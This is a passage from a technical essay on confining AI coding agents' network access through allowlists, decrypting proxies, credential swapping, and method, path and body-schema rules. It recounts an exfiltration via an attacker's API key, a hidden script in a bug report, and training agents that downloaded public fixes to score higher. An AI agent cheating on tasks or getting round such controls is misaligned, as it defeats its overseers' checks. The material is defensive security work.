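Replacing wildcards with exact hostnames would remove most of the rented storage from the 205-domain list. But the provider decides which functions share a hostname. Anthropic serves both its models and its file storage from `api.anthropic.com`, so Cowork's proxy could not have allowed one and blocked the other by hostname. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the Kubernetes platform, restricts destinations about as tightly as an allowlist can. Its code-running sandboxes normally get no outside access, and the agent can reach only name lookup, an internal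 gateway and, typically, one model endpoint. But a model endpoint is the same kind of host for which the allowlist failed in Cowork. For tasks that need wider access, the design adds an inspecting proxy and an approval step.

Short lists also interfere with work. Even with 205 domains on the list, 500 of the 2,051 trials for which Davidovich and colleagues had complete evidence had at least one blocked connection. Operators who see these blocks have a reason to add entries.

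A private mirror suits the package registry better. The coding agent never contacts the public registry, and the company decides who has an account on the mirror. However, a mirror normally fetches packages from outside, so it has the access that the agent lacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* relates this to complete mediation: restricting an agent's direct connections doesn't achieve it while a shared service can make outside requests for the agent. Storage that several agents can write to also gives them a way to communicate. A mirror with a fixed set of packages, no fetching on request and read-only access would avoid both problems. For such a host, a destination rule might be enough. But the mirror's configuration then has to limit the operations, and the paper warns that large, general-purpose services are difficult to configure correctly.

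Some providers give each customer a separate hostname. According to *Claude Desktop's Enterprise Surface, a Thousand Versions Later*, a post on a personal blog, an organisation that runs Claude through Microsoft's Azure enters its own resource name, and the application adds a hostname starting with that name to the sandbox's allowlist. If the service accepts only that customer's credentials at that address, the operator can block keys from other accounts without decrypting any traffic. This is probably the best of the three options where a provider offers it. It still depends on the hostname leading to the right endpoint, which shared infrastructure can undermine, and a wildcard in the allowlist would remove the protection. The agent can also still perform every operation on the customer's own account.

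Narrower credentials can help restrict which functions an agent uses at an approved destination. If a code-hosting site issues a token that may propose changes but not delete branches, the site will refuse the deletion. But that limit applies only to that token, and another token has its own permissions, so an operator needs to control both the account and the operations. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* similarly notes that confining a network to trusted resources prevents broad unintended access but still leaves customers with fine-grained decisions to make.

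When all customers share one hostname, the provider can still help block requests from unapproved accounts. Anthropic offers this to Enterprise plans and to organisations that use its developer Console. The customer's proxy adds a header to each request that lists the approved organisations, and Anthropic blocks requests from any other organisation, including those made with an API key. Anthropic's servers had no such list in the Cowork case. OpenAI has a similar header for ChatGPT workspaces. Anthropic tells administrators to overwrite the header on every request instead of adding it only when it is missing, presumably so that software inside the network cannot supply its own list. A proxy cannot add or overwrite a header in a request it can't read, so the setup instructions require TLS inspection.

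## Reading the request: decryption, credentials and rules on method and path

A proxy has to read the coding agent's request to distinguish proposing a change from deleting a branch, and for HTTPS that means decrypting it. TLS is designed to stop anyone between the two ends from doing this, so the operator has to make the software in the sandbox accept the proxy in place of the real site.

### Decrypting the connection

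When a client connects to a site over HTTPS, the site presents a certificate that ties its hostname to a public key. The client accepts it if a certificate authority (CA) on its list of trusted authorities has signed it. For TLS termination, the operator creates a private CA, adds its certificate to the trusted list inside the sandbox, and keeps its signing key with the proxy. A call to the code-hosting site then goes like this:

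1. The agent's software asks the proxy for a connection to `api.codehost.example`, and the proxy checks the name against the allowlist.
2. The proxy completes the TLS handshake itself. It creates a certificate for that hostname on the spot and signs it with the private CA.
3. The client finds the CA on its trusted list and sends the request. The proxy decrypts it and can read the method, path, headers and body.
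4. The proxy applies its rules. If the request breaks one, the proxy returns an error and sends nothing to the site.
5. If the request passes, the proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real site, checks the site's certificate, and sends the request on. The response returns by the same route.

The client only ever sees the substitute certificate, so a proxy that is careless in the last step leaves nobody checking the real one.

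As with destination control, the proxy has to be the only way out of the sandbox. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw, who works at the AI company V7, describes a firewall that lets each sandbox reach only the proxy's address and port. Joos and Pradel do the same in the operating system by refusing connections to any outside address other than the proxy's. Their proxy reads the method, URL and body of each web request, but only the host and port of other TCP traffic. HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, runs over UDP and needs separate treatment. Freestyle, a sandbox provider, rejects UDP on port 443 so that clients fall back to HTTPS over TCP, which the proxy can inspect.

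An operator also has to make sure that the proxy decrypts the right connections. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, the proxy checks individual requests only if the policy entry for a host names a protocol, such as `rest`. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the proxy lets traffic to other permitted hosts through without inspecting it. If an operator leaves out the protocol line, the policy therefore still controls whether the agent can reach the host, but not what it sends there.

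### Replacing the credential

Even when an agent can reach only approved hosts, it may use the wrong account or perform the wrong operation, and the service it calls may send requests on to other hosts. Decrypting the traffic doesn't prevent any of these by itself, but it makes use of the wrong account fairly easy to prevent, because the proxy can then decide which credential a request carries.

In simedw's setup, the sandbox contains a placeholder for each API key only so that software expecting a key will start. The proxy replaces the placeholder in each outgoing request's authentication header with the real key, which it fetches from a store outside the sandbox. The coding agent's request would leave the sandbox with `Authorization: Bearer placeholder` and reach the code-hosting site with the company's token.

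This is called credential injection, and people often recommend it because it prevents credential theft. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* explains that an attacker who takes over the sandbox gets only tokens that work nowhere except through the proxy. But keeping the company's key secret would not have helped in the Cowork case, where the request carried the attacker's key. To close the account gap, the proxy has to remove whatever credential the agent supplied. A proxy that swaps its own placeholders but forwards any other key unchanged would protect the company's key and still let the attacker's through. Docker's proxy overwrites the header, so an attacker's key should not get through to the services it manages. Cowork's repaired proxy rejects the request instead. Rejection seems better for an investigator, since an overwritten request looks like an ordinary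 call to the company's own account.

The proxy has to cover every place where a service accepts a key. Some APIs take the key as part of the URL, and fnox, a tool for managing secrets, can insert it there. OpenShell can also replace placeholders in request bodies, buffering up to 256 KiB in memory to do so. A service may repeat the key in its response, so the proxy from varlock, another secrets tool, removes the real value before the response reaches the agent.

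Injection also has a drawback, because any program in the sandbox can use the company's authority without having the key. In *Caging the Agents*, a sidecar container holds the keys, and the agent calls it at a local address. An attacker who compromises the agent can use that interface but does not get the keys. The sidecar limits the rate, destination and size of requests, but a single request to delete a branch would satisfy all three limits. fnox shows a stricter setup, in which the proxy supplies a GitHub token only for `GET`, `POST` and `PATCH` requests under one owner's repositories, so a `DELETE` request would not receive the token.

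### Limiting the method and path

For the coding agent, a policy on the code-hosting site could be as short as this:

```
GET    /repos/acme/shop/**       allow
POST   /repos/acme/shop/pulls    allow
*      **                        deny
```

The agent can then read the repository through the API and propose a change, but it can't delete a branch or write to somebody else's repository. This closes most of the operation gap, except for details in the request body, such as the branch that a proposal targets.

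Many operators start with a simpler rule that allows only reading. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes one for Codex cloud, its hosted coding agent. The operator can restrict requests to `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, in addition to setting a list of domains. Checking the method requires decryption. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), an independent guide to the command-line version of Codex, explains that the tool's read-only mode turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy can't distinguish reads from writes inside an encrypted tunnel.

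Even with decryption, a rule on methods alone blocks some reads. Git downloads code over HTTPS by sending a `POST` to a path ending in `git-upload-pack`, so an agent restricted to the three methods could read files through the API but not clone the repository. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* includes a rule that allows `POST` on that path. Pushing code also uses `POST`, but on a different path, so the rule allows cloning without allowing pushes.

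GraphQL, a query language that some services offer as an API, is harder to restrict. Clients usually send every operation as a `POST` to one path, whether it reads data (a "query") or changes it (a "mutation"). A rule on method and path has to allow both or block both, so the proxy must parse the body to tell them apart. OpenShell does this for bodies of up to 64 KiB by default, and its `read-only` setting permits only queries. Some clients shorten their requests by sending a hash of an operation stored on the server, so the proxy has no operation to parse. OpenShell refuses such requests unless the operator has registered what each hash means. The GraphQL policy in MuleSoft's Omni Gateway forwards them to the service without checking them.

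A rule on methods also lets some harmful requests through. A developer can build a URL that deletes a record when it is fetched, and a `GET` can carry data out in its URL. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report with a hidden script that posts the latest commit message to an outside server. The method restriction would block that `POST`, but a commit message is short enough to send in the URL of a `GET`. If the agent can only reach a few hosts, the data ends up in those hosts' logs, which an attacker usually can't read. That protection is weaker on hosts that show customers the requests made to their own pages or storage, because the attacker could be a customer. Exact paths and fixed query parameters leave less room for data than a pattern such as `/repos/acme/shop/**`.

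Starting with broad access and taking operations away is also risky. One of NVIDIA's examples grants read-write access to GitHub's API, then denies submitting reviews and changing the rules that protect branches. It still allows merging a proposed change, because GitHub uses `PUT` for that and the example permits `PUT`. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of forgotten prohibition. The pattern for reviews, `/repos/*/pulls/*/reviews`, may not work either. A GitHub repository takes up two parts of the path, the owner and the name. If `*` stops at a slash, as it does in many pattern languages, the rule will never match.

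### Rules for a particular task: Avalon-M1

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) had to write rules of this kind to stop agents from looking up answers. They trained a language model in 147 environments by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. Some tasks involved real bugs in open-source projects, and the fixes were already public. In one audit, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project's code or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The team could not always disconnect the network, because preparing a task meant cloning repositories and installing dependencies.

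Their egress proxy therefore checks each request inside the TLS tunnel against a policy for that sandbox. The proxy first applies an ordered list of allow and deny rules on host, path and method, then presets for common package registries, and refuses any request that matches neither. It returns HTTP status 403 with the reason, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. An audit mode logs what a policy would refuse without blocking it. An environment can use a broad policy during setup and switch to a narrower one before the agent's first command. The switch is complete only when the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old policy.

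In the machine-learning environments, the policy allows Python packages and pre-trained models but blocks datasets from Hugging Face, which also hosts models. Models and datasets are both downloads, so a read-only rule could not separate them.

Onward requests were a problem in tasks that used the programming language Go. Go's public module proxy fetches code from hosting sites for its users, so the agent could use it to get later versions of the project it was supposed to fix. Zarov and colleagues put deny rules for the project and its forks ahead of the preset that allows the rest of the module proxy. These rules block only the listed paths, and every new project needs a new list. The header block in Cowork's repair has a similar limit. Neither method controls what an approved service does in general.

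The scores explain why the team built the policies but don't measure how well the policies work. They also suggest that a policy has to fit the task as well as the host, because access to a project's later versions is harmless in most coding work but ruins this kind of training.

### What decryption costs

A decrypting proxy can read every prompt, file and credential that passes through it, and can alter responses, including the commands that a model issues to the agent. Third-party API routers, which relay requests from agents to model providers, have the same access. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers in which 9 inserted malicious tool calls and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. These proportions don't apply to a company that runs its own proxy, because it doesn't have to trust an outside operator,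 but attackers can still compromise the proxy software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two compromised versions of its gateway software were available from Python's package registry for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. Customers who ran the official Docker image weren't affected because the image pins its dependencies to fixed versions.

Hiding the plaintext from whoever runs the proxy can reduce this exposure. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, put the part of a router that handles plaintext in an enclave, a region of a computer that even its administrator can't read. The client verifies a signed fingerprint of the enclave's code before sending anything. This adds about 6 milliseconds per request. However, the 851 lines of trusted code only relay bodies unchanged. A proxy that parses requests and applies rules would need more code in the enclave,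 and the fingerprint proves only which code is running, not that it is correct.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Connection Escrow*, avoids TLS termination. A probe in the Linux kernel copies the data that a program passes to its encryption library, and an interceptor holds back the encrypted version until the copy passes a check. The program keeps its encrypted connection to the real site, and the interceptor never has a key, so it can't replace a credential. The method also assumes that the program sends what the probe copied. Gopalakrishna acknowledges that hostile code can break this assumption, and recommends the method only for an honest agent that encounters hostile text. For the coding agent, which runs other people's test scripts, TLS termination is safer in this respect because the proxy forwards the same request that it checked.

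Decryption also causes more everyday compatibility problems. Different programs keep their lists of trusted CAs in different places, and simedw sets five environment variables to cover the common ones. If one is missing, some program will report a TLS error, and an agent may respond by turning off certificate checks, possibly in the code it is writing for the company. Some programs accept only a specific certificate and may reject the proxy's whatever the settings. Others identify themselves with a certificate of their own, which the proxy can't present for them unless it has the matching private key. OpenShell lets operators exempt such connections from decryption, but it can then control only their destination.

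The trust settings also need protection from the code the agent works on. Anthropic says that in some Claude Desktop sessions, Claude Code ignores certificate and proxy settings from a repository's own files, so a downloaded project can't redirect the connection.

Model APIs usually send their responses in small pieces as the model produces them, and a proxy that waited for the whole response would make the agent wait too. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal handles this in its gateway for calls to AI models, which is built on the open-source proxy Envoy. The gateway holds the whole request while a separate service checks it, because the name of the requested model is in the body. By default, the response passes through a filter inside the proxy without waiting for the separate service. Voice calls are harder to handle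 because one connection can last 30 minutes. The gateway forwards audio as it arrives, and when PayPal replaces a copy of the proxy, the old copy keeps running for up to an hour so that its calls can finish.

In a benchmark with a simulated model service, PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, while handling more than 2,200 requests per second. At the median delay, a few hundred requests would add only a second or two to a task, although the benchmark left out processing responses and some policies would add more. Joos and Pradel's model-based checkpoint added 47 seconds per task. The two figures measure different things, but fixed rules on requests clearly add much less delay.

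### Where to put the checkpoint

| Position | What it can know about the caller | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's virtual machine | the session | an agent that takes over the machine could disable it |
| Beside the agent, outside its sandbox | the sandbox and its task | every host that runs agents needs one |
| Company gateway | the person or application | it holds many credentials and sees only traffic sent to it |
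| The service | the account | it doesn't know the company's task |

Zarov and colleagues make a strong case against putting the checkpoint inside the sandbox. Their agents have administrator rights there and can rewrite almost any file, so the team trusts nothing in the sandbox and keeps the network rules outside. Anthropic put Cowork's repaired proxy inside the virtual machine so that it could identify which session a request came from, but a proxy just outside the machine can do this too. In simedw's setup, each run gets a short-lived token that its software presents to the proxy. The agent can read this token, so the proxy must still limit what each run may do.

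A company gateway can apply one set of rules to everyone. PayPal's gateway serves more than 12,000 developers, who present an internal credential and never receive a model provider's key. The gateway checks each developer's current position in the company before fetching the provider's key, and it rejects requests if the checking service is down. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that holding credentials for every provider makes the gateway a valuable target.

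A gateway also needs a network rule that blocks every other route out of the agent's environment. Gopalakrishna objects to proxies in general because a program can avoid them by opening its own connection. A direct call to a model API would fail without a key, but it would succeed with a stranger's key, as it did in Cowork.

For the coding agent, a proxy beside the sandbox looks like the best place for rules about the repository, because those rules change with each task. A gateway suits the model API, where the whole company can share one account and one set of limits. A narrow token from the code-hosting site would add a limit that still holds if the proxy fails. If the proxy also decrypts calls to the model API, an intruder could read the company's prompts in two places, so it may be better for the proxy to pass those calls to the gateway without decrypting them.

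## Validating the body: a worked example with a model API

A policy on method and path lets the coding agent propose changes to `acme/shop`, but each proposal can target any branch, because the branch name is in the request body. To hold the agent to `main`, the proxy has to compare the body with a schema. JSON Schema is a widely used language for writing schemas, and one for this call could look like this:

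```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["title", "head", "base"],
  "properties": {
    "title": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 120},
    "head": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 60},
    "base": {"enum": ["main"]}
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The body must be an object, which is JSON's term for a set of named fields. `required` lists the fields that every request must contain, and `type` sets the kind of value each field holds. `maxLength` limits the length of a string, and `minimum` and `maximum` set the range of a number. `enum` lists the only permitted values, so a proposal to change `production` fails. Setting `additionalProperties` to `false` rejects any field that the schema doesn't name.

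A JSON Schema is permissive unless its author makes it strict. By default, it constrains the fields it names and lets all others through. A numeric limit also has no effect on a value of the wrong type, so `"maximum": 16000` without a `type` accepts the string `"64000"`. If the body contains nested objects, the schema has to forbid unknown fields in each one separately.

Houlamy and colleagues found a case where a number needed a limit. Their system, SplitBench, grades coding agents on benchmark tasks by having a trusted program judge the output of the agent's code. For one task, that program used a number from the output to decide how much memory to allocate, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. They then capped the memory of every such program, which also helps when someone forgets a limit in a schema.

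A schema can also make one field depend on another. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, built a fictitious bank tool in which transfers above $10,000 need an approval code. One version explained this only in the tool's description, while the other put it in the schema as an `if`/`then` rule. Both rejected a $12,500 transfer sent without the code. The version without the rule returned only "transfer rejected", but the other returned an error naming the missing field. The agent then copied the code from the user's prompt, and the second attempt succeeded. Caldeira withheld the code from the first call because a capable model often includes it straight away, so the example shows how an agent can use a precise error but not how often it would need one. A schema also can't verify that a transfer was really approved. The code here was a fixed demonstration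 value, and Caldeira says that in production a server would have to check the approval.

### Listing what is permitted

An operator could search each request for things known to be harmful instead of describing the permitted requests. Suppose the company doesn't want its coding agent to use the web search that Anthropic runs on its servers. A client turns on this search by naming the tool in the request, so the proxy could refuse any request that contains the name.

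The tool's name is hard to match because it changes with each version. Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists three versions of web search, from `web_search_20250305` to `web_search_20260318`, and four of a related tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic releases a new version when a tool's behaviour changes and keeps older ones available. A rule written for the earliest web search name would miss the two later ones. Searching the whole body for `web_search` would catch all three, but it would also block the coding agent whenever the code it was working on contained that phrase.

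Even a perfect rule about web search doesn't cover the other ways to use Anthropic's servers. The hosted advisor tool takes its own model name, which isn't covered by a rule that checks only the request's main `model` field. The optional `fallbacks` field can also bring in other models, because it lets Anthropic retry a declined request on substitutes. An operator who forbids features one by one has to know about every such feature.

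It is simpler to describe the tools the agent does need. A tool the company defines has a name and a description of its input, and its type is either absent or `custom`. Like an allowlist of hosts, a schema that permits only this form rejects everything else, so it blocks every hosted tool, including those Anthropic has yet to release.

### A schema for the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent uses Anthropic's Messages API. The model names below come from *Create a Message*, a current Anthropic reference for the call. Most of the field names come from *Create*, a slightly older Anthropic reference that gives them in JSON.

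Each request contains the conversation so far, as a list of messages, and may describe tools that the agent's software can run. When the model calls a tool, the response contains a `tool_use` block with the tool's name and input. The agent's software runs the tool and puts the output in a `tool_result` block in its next request. The schema has to allow both kinds of block, or the agent could not continue after its first tool call.

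The proxy first checks the host, method and path:

```
POST   api.anthropic.com/v1/messages    allow if the body fits the schema
*      api.anthropic.com/**             deny
```

It then compares the body with this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["model", "max_tokens", "messages"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "model": {"enum": ["claude-opus-5-5", "claude-haiku-5-5"]},
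    "max_tokens": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 16000},
    "stream": {"type": "boolean"},
    "system": {"$ref": "#/$defs/text"},
    "messages": {"type": "array", "maxItems": 500, "items": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["role", "content"],
      "additionalProperties": false,
      "properties": {
        "role": {"enum": ["user", "assistant"]},
        "content": {"anyOf": [
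          {"$ref": "#/$defs/text"},
          {"type": "array", "items": {"$ref": "#/$defs/block"}}
        ]}
      }
    }},
    "tools": {"type": "array", "maxItems": 20, "items": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["name", "input_schema"],
      "additionalProperties": false,
      "properties": {
        "type": {"const": "custom"},
        "name": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 64},
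        "description": {"$ref": "#/$defs/text"},
        "input_schema": {"type": "object"}
      }
    }}
  },
  "$defs": {
    "text": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 100000},
    "id": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 100},
    "block": {"oneOf": [
      {"type": "object", "additionalProperties": false,
       "required": ["type", "text"],
       "properties": {
         "type": {"const": "text"},
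         "text": {"$ref": "#/$defs/text"}}},
      {"type": "object", "additionalProperties": false,
       "required": ["type", "id", "name", "input"],
       "properties": {
         "type": {"const": "tool_use"},
         "id": {"$ref": "#/$defs/id"},
         "name": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 64},
         "input": {"type": "object"}}},
      {"type": "object", "additionalProperties": false,
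       "required": ["type", "tool_use_id", "content"],
       "properties": {
         "type": {"const": "tool_result"},
         "tool_use_id": {"$ref": "#/$defs/id"},
         "content": {"$ref": "#/$defs/text"}}}
    ]}
  }
}
```

`const` permits exactly one value, and `$ref` reuses a definition from the end of the schema. References in JSON Schema can also point to outside addresses. Caldeira warns that software must not follow these automatically. A proxy that did so would make outside requests of its own.

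`max_tokens` limits only the length of the model's reply, while `maxLength` and `maxItems` limit how much the agent sends. These limits are generous because a coding agent sends a lot of code. The `input` and `input_schema` objects can hold any fields because each tool has its own fields. Like the text, these objects can still carry private data.

The schema leaves out several features that Anthropic supports, for different reasons:

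- An image or PDF can be given as a web address, and Anthropic's servers then have to fetch it.
- A message can also refer to a stored file by its `file_id`. The file's contents aren't in the request, so the proxy has nothing to check.
- The `mcp_servers` field names remote tool servers, with an address and optionally a token for each, and Anthropic's servers connect to them.
- Provider-hosted tools run outside the company's network.

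An agent that works with screenshots could still send them if the operator allowed image blocks whose data is in the request itself.

### Four requests

An ordinary request from the coding agent might have this body:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "max_tokens": 4000,
  "messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "Find the rounding bug."}],
  "tools": [{"name": "run_tests", "input_schema": {"type": "object"}}]
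}
```

The request for hosted search replaces `run_tests` with `{"type": "web_search_20260318", "name": "web_search"}`. Another request keeps `run_tests` and adds the field `"thread": {"type": "create"}`. The upload is a `POST` to `/v1/files`. Anthropic's *Files* shows that this endpoint belongs to the same API.

| Request | Destination rule | Method and path | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | allowed | allowed | allowed |
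| File upload | allowed | refused | not needed |
| Hosted web search | allowed | allowed | refused: wrong tool type, no `input_schema` |
| Extra field `thread` | allowed | allowed | refused: unknown field |

The destination rule has to allow all four requests because they go to the same host. A rule on method and path is enough to stop the upload, and the proxy can refuse it before reading the file. The schema doesn't cover the account, so the credential still needs its own check. The schema would reject a message that referred to a file already in the account, because it permits none of the three kinds of block that Anthropic's *Files API* describes for such references (`document`, `image` and `container_upload`).

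The remaining two requests show why the proxy has to read the body. They have the same method and path as the ordinary call, so a rule that checked only those would let them through.

The `thread` field is a fairly harmless convenience that lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation, so that later requests contain only the new messages. A proxy that relied on finding the whole conversation in each request would then miss most of it. The schema rejects the field, even though someone writing the schema in the spring could not have listed it as forbidden, because Anthropic's name for this beta feature carries a date in August 2026.

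### Tools that run on the provider's servers

Hosted search deserves more attention than the other refused features because it gives the agent web access that its network rules don't cover. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, tools differ mainly in where their code runs. If the coding agent's own software fetches a web page, the connection starts in the sandbox, and the egress proxy can refuse the host. With a provider-hosted tool, the agent sends a request to the model API, and Anthropic's servers contact the search service or website and return the results in the API's response.

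This is a form of the onward-request gap, except that here the provider offers the onward request as a normal feature. Anthropic says in its documentation for companies that run Claude Desktop through another model provider that the list of allowed hosts limits page fetches and shell commands in Cowork sessions, but not searches that the provider runs. Those searches need no firewall rule beyond the one for the model API. An administrator who left the list empty could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent had no access to the web. Removing search requires a separate setting.

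The data that leaves may be small but can still matter, because the model writes each search query from its context, which for the coding agent includes the company's code. The query may also pass through more companies than the operator expects. DigitalOcean's *How to Use Server-Side Tools* explains that this cloud provider sends web searches to an outside service, Exa, whichever model the customer uses. Page fetches go to Anthropic's own fetch service if the model is one of Anthropic's, and to Exa otherwise. Changing the `model` field can therefore change which company receives the address of a fetched page.

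A tool's name doesn't always show where it runs. Anthropic's `bash` tool runs on the client, while its `code_execution` tool runs on Anthropic's servers. DigitalOcean lists "Bash/Local Shell" among its server-side tools, although it runs commands on the local machine. Anthropic and DigitalOcean put client-side and server-side tools in a single `tools` list, and OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes a similar call that can use either the customer's own code or built-in search. An operator therefore has to look up where each tool runs before permitting it.

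A company can limit hosted search without banning it. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes domain filtering, so a schema could permit the tool only when the request contains a fixed list of domains, which Anthropic's servers would then enforce. The response also includes a `server_tool_use` block with the query, which a decrypting proxy could record, but only after the search had run. For Claude Desktop, a company can instead direct searches to a server it runs. This keeps the search index inside its network, but the model provider still receives the query as part of the conversation.

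Whichever option an operator chooses, the rule should be in the proxy as well as in the agent's settings. A test script can send its own request to the model API, and if the proxy adds the company's credential, the request will work. Turning off search in the agent's software wouldn't affect that script, but the schema would, because the proxy applies it to every request.

### The relay in SplitBench

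SplitBench restricts calls to a model API in much this way. The agent under test has at most two routes out of its environment. One is an egress proxy for the websites the task allows. The other is a relay that adds the provider's credential to model requests and, by default, forwards only inference requests (those for the model's next output).

Houlamy and colleagues chose this default for two reasons. Several test runs may share one account with the provider, so an agent could store something there for a later run to retrieve. Hosted tools would also let the agent search the web without using the egress proxy. An operator can turn hosted tools back on, but SplitBench's network policy won't cover their traffic.

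To see whether SplitBench changed the results, the researchers had two agents attempt 180 tasks twice under SplitBench and twice in the benchmarks' original ("native") setup.

| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT 6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Median time, native | 152 seconds | 279 seconds |
| Median time, SplitBench | 157 seconds | 280 seconds |
| Tasks passed, native | 121 and 120 of 180 | 142 and 142 of 179 |
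| Tasks passed, SplitBench | 118 and 125 of 180 | 140 and 134 of 179 |

These figures suggest that an agent can do this kind of work through a restrictive relay without a large loss. They are weak evidence about the relay's own effect, because no run changed only the relay. SplitBench also limited the agents to approved websites, turned off the provider's web search, and discarded software they had installed outside the task's files. Some of these changes could hide the effects of others. For instance, an agent that can't search the web might finish sooner, offsetting a delay in the relay.

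The pass counts also vary too much between runs for a fine comparison. Under SplitBench, Sonnet passed seven more tasks in the second run than in the first, and GPT passed six fewer, with the same setup each time. Apart from GPT's second run, the differences between SplitBench and the native setup are smaller than these changes. The change of grader probably explains little of the difference, because the two graders agreed in 98.7% of comparisons when they judged the same files.

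PayPal's benchmark is better evidence on speed, though it comes from a different gateway. Neither study measured how much work it takes to write and update the rules, which for a schema is likely to be a bigger burden than any slowdown.

### Writing and maintaining the schema

The coding agent's schema permits six of the more than two dozen top-level request fields that Anthropic documents. That might be enough for a small agent that the company wrote itself, but it would not be enough for Claude Code. Anthropic says that Claude Code sends its full set of features when it uses the Messages format, even if the provider behind a company's gateway supports fewer.

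Some of the schema's omissions affect ordinary work. It has no `cache_control` field, which clients use to avoid paying full price for text they send repeatedly. It also has no block for the model's thinking, so the proxy would refuse a request that included thinking from earlier in the conversation. An operator would have to add both and decide how tightly to restrict what each may contain.

The headers need a list as well. Clients use the `anthropic-beta` header to turn on experimental features, and Anthropic tells companies with a gateway to forward it because Claude Code may otherwise lose functions. Anthropic's current reference lists 49 non-deprecated values for this header, 24 of which have dates from July 2026 or later. Someone has to work out which values are relevant to sending messages, since many are not.

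LiteLLM's *Incident Report* describes an outage caused by a client changing faster than the systems that receive its requests. Claude Code began sending new beta headers, and LiteLLM's gateway forwarded them to every provider without checking whether that provider supported them. Calls to Anthropic worked, but Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds returned errors. Here the providers rejected the requests, but a company's own strict proxy would have caused the same kind of outage if nobody had updated its allowlist.

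Operators can reduce this work by disabling some of the client's features. The documentation for agentgateway, an open-source gateway for agents, mentions a setting that disables Claude Code's experimental features, for users whose requests fail with the message "Extra inputs are not permitted". The schema then has fewer fields to cover, but developers lose those features.

New models can also require changes to the schema. Clients could force Claude Fable 5 to use a particular tool, but Fable 5.1 returns an error if they try. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends asking for the tool in the prompt instead and adding `strict: true` to its definition, which ensures that the model's input matches the tool's schema. If a company followed this advice, the coding agent's schema would reject the new requests because it doesn't list `strict`. The list of permitted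 models also needs updating. Anthropic scheduled the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November 2026, so a schema that permitted only that model would have become useless on that date.

The provider's schema is a good starting point for field names and types, but the operator then has to delete everything that the task doesn't need. Caldeira recommends that a tool's published schema mirror the rules that the underlying service enforces. This makes sense for reliability, since the agent then learns about errors before the service does any work. But it doesn't confine the agent, because a complete description of Anthropic's API permits everything the API supports, including hosted search, remote tool servers and stored files.

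The operator can find out what the schema is missing before blocking anything. Caldeira suggests running a strict schema on a separate route alongside the old one and comparing how many calls each rejects. An audit mode like the one in *Avalon-M1* would serve the same purpose. A week of the coding agent's logged requests would probably reveal the caching fields, the thinking blocks and most other omissions. The operator would still have to decide whether to allow each one, because the log may include fields that the agent should not be allowed to send.

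## Turning raw requests into named operations

The body schema can restrict the coding agent's proposals to `main` because its author knew that a `POST` to `/repos/acme/shop/pulls` proposes a change. Many people who decide what an agent may do don't know this, and would rather write "may propose changes, may not delete branches". To write policies this way, they need someone to map each kind of request to a named operation, such as `ProposeChange` or `DeleteBranch`.

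A map helps even more with a browser agent, which clicks and types instead of writing API calls. The browser sandbox ceLLMate uses a map to name the requests those actions produce.

### How ceLLMate maps and checks requests

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) implements the sandbox as a Chrome extension, so it can read requests inside the browser without a decrypting proxy. Its map, called an agent sitemap, should contain an entry for every security-relevant operation on a site. Each entry gives the operation's name and a plain description, along with the request's method, URL pattern and sometimes body.

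Suppose a user asks the agent to look at their Amazon cart and check out if the total is no more than $50. Three entries and the resulting decisions would be:

| Request to Amazon | Name | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /gp/cart/view.html*` | `ViewCart` | allow |
| `POST /cart*` | `UpdateCart` | refuse, since no selected policy covers it |
| `POST /checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` | `PlaceOrder` | allow if the total is at most $50 |

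A policy lists operations by name and allows them, denies them or applies a condition. A condition runs a short function, which here compares the order total with the user's limit. The total appears only on the checkout page, so the entry for `PlaceOrder` also specifies where on the page to find it. ceLLMate stores the value because the page is gone by the time the order goes out. If the agent changes a quantity and checks out immediately, the stored total may be wrong, so ceLLMate slows down rapid actions to give the page time to update. A per-order limit would still permit two orders of $49. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count matching requests and block any beyond a set number.

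A language model selects the policies for each task from a prepared library. It sees only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page can't influence the selection. Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 tasks, and each model chose exactly the right policies for at least 94% of the tasks in every category. For the 32 shopping tasks that also needed values such as a spending limit, the models got everything right in 81% to 97% of cases. In one error, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. A missing policy only stops the work, but an extra one gives the agent access it doesn't need. The user has to confirm the selection and may catch such errors if they read it.

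### Who writes the map, and what happens to gaps

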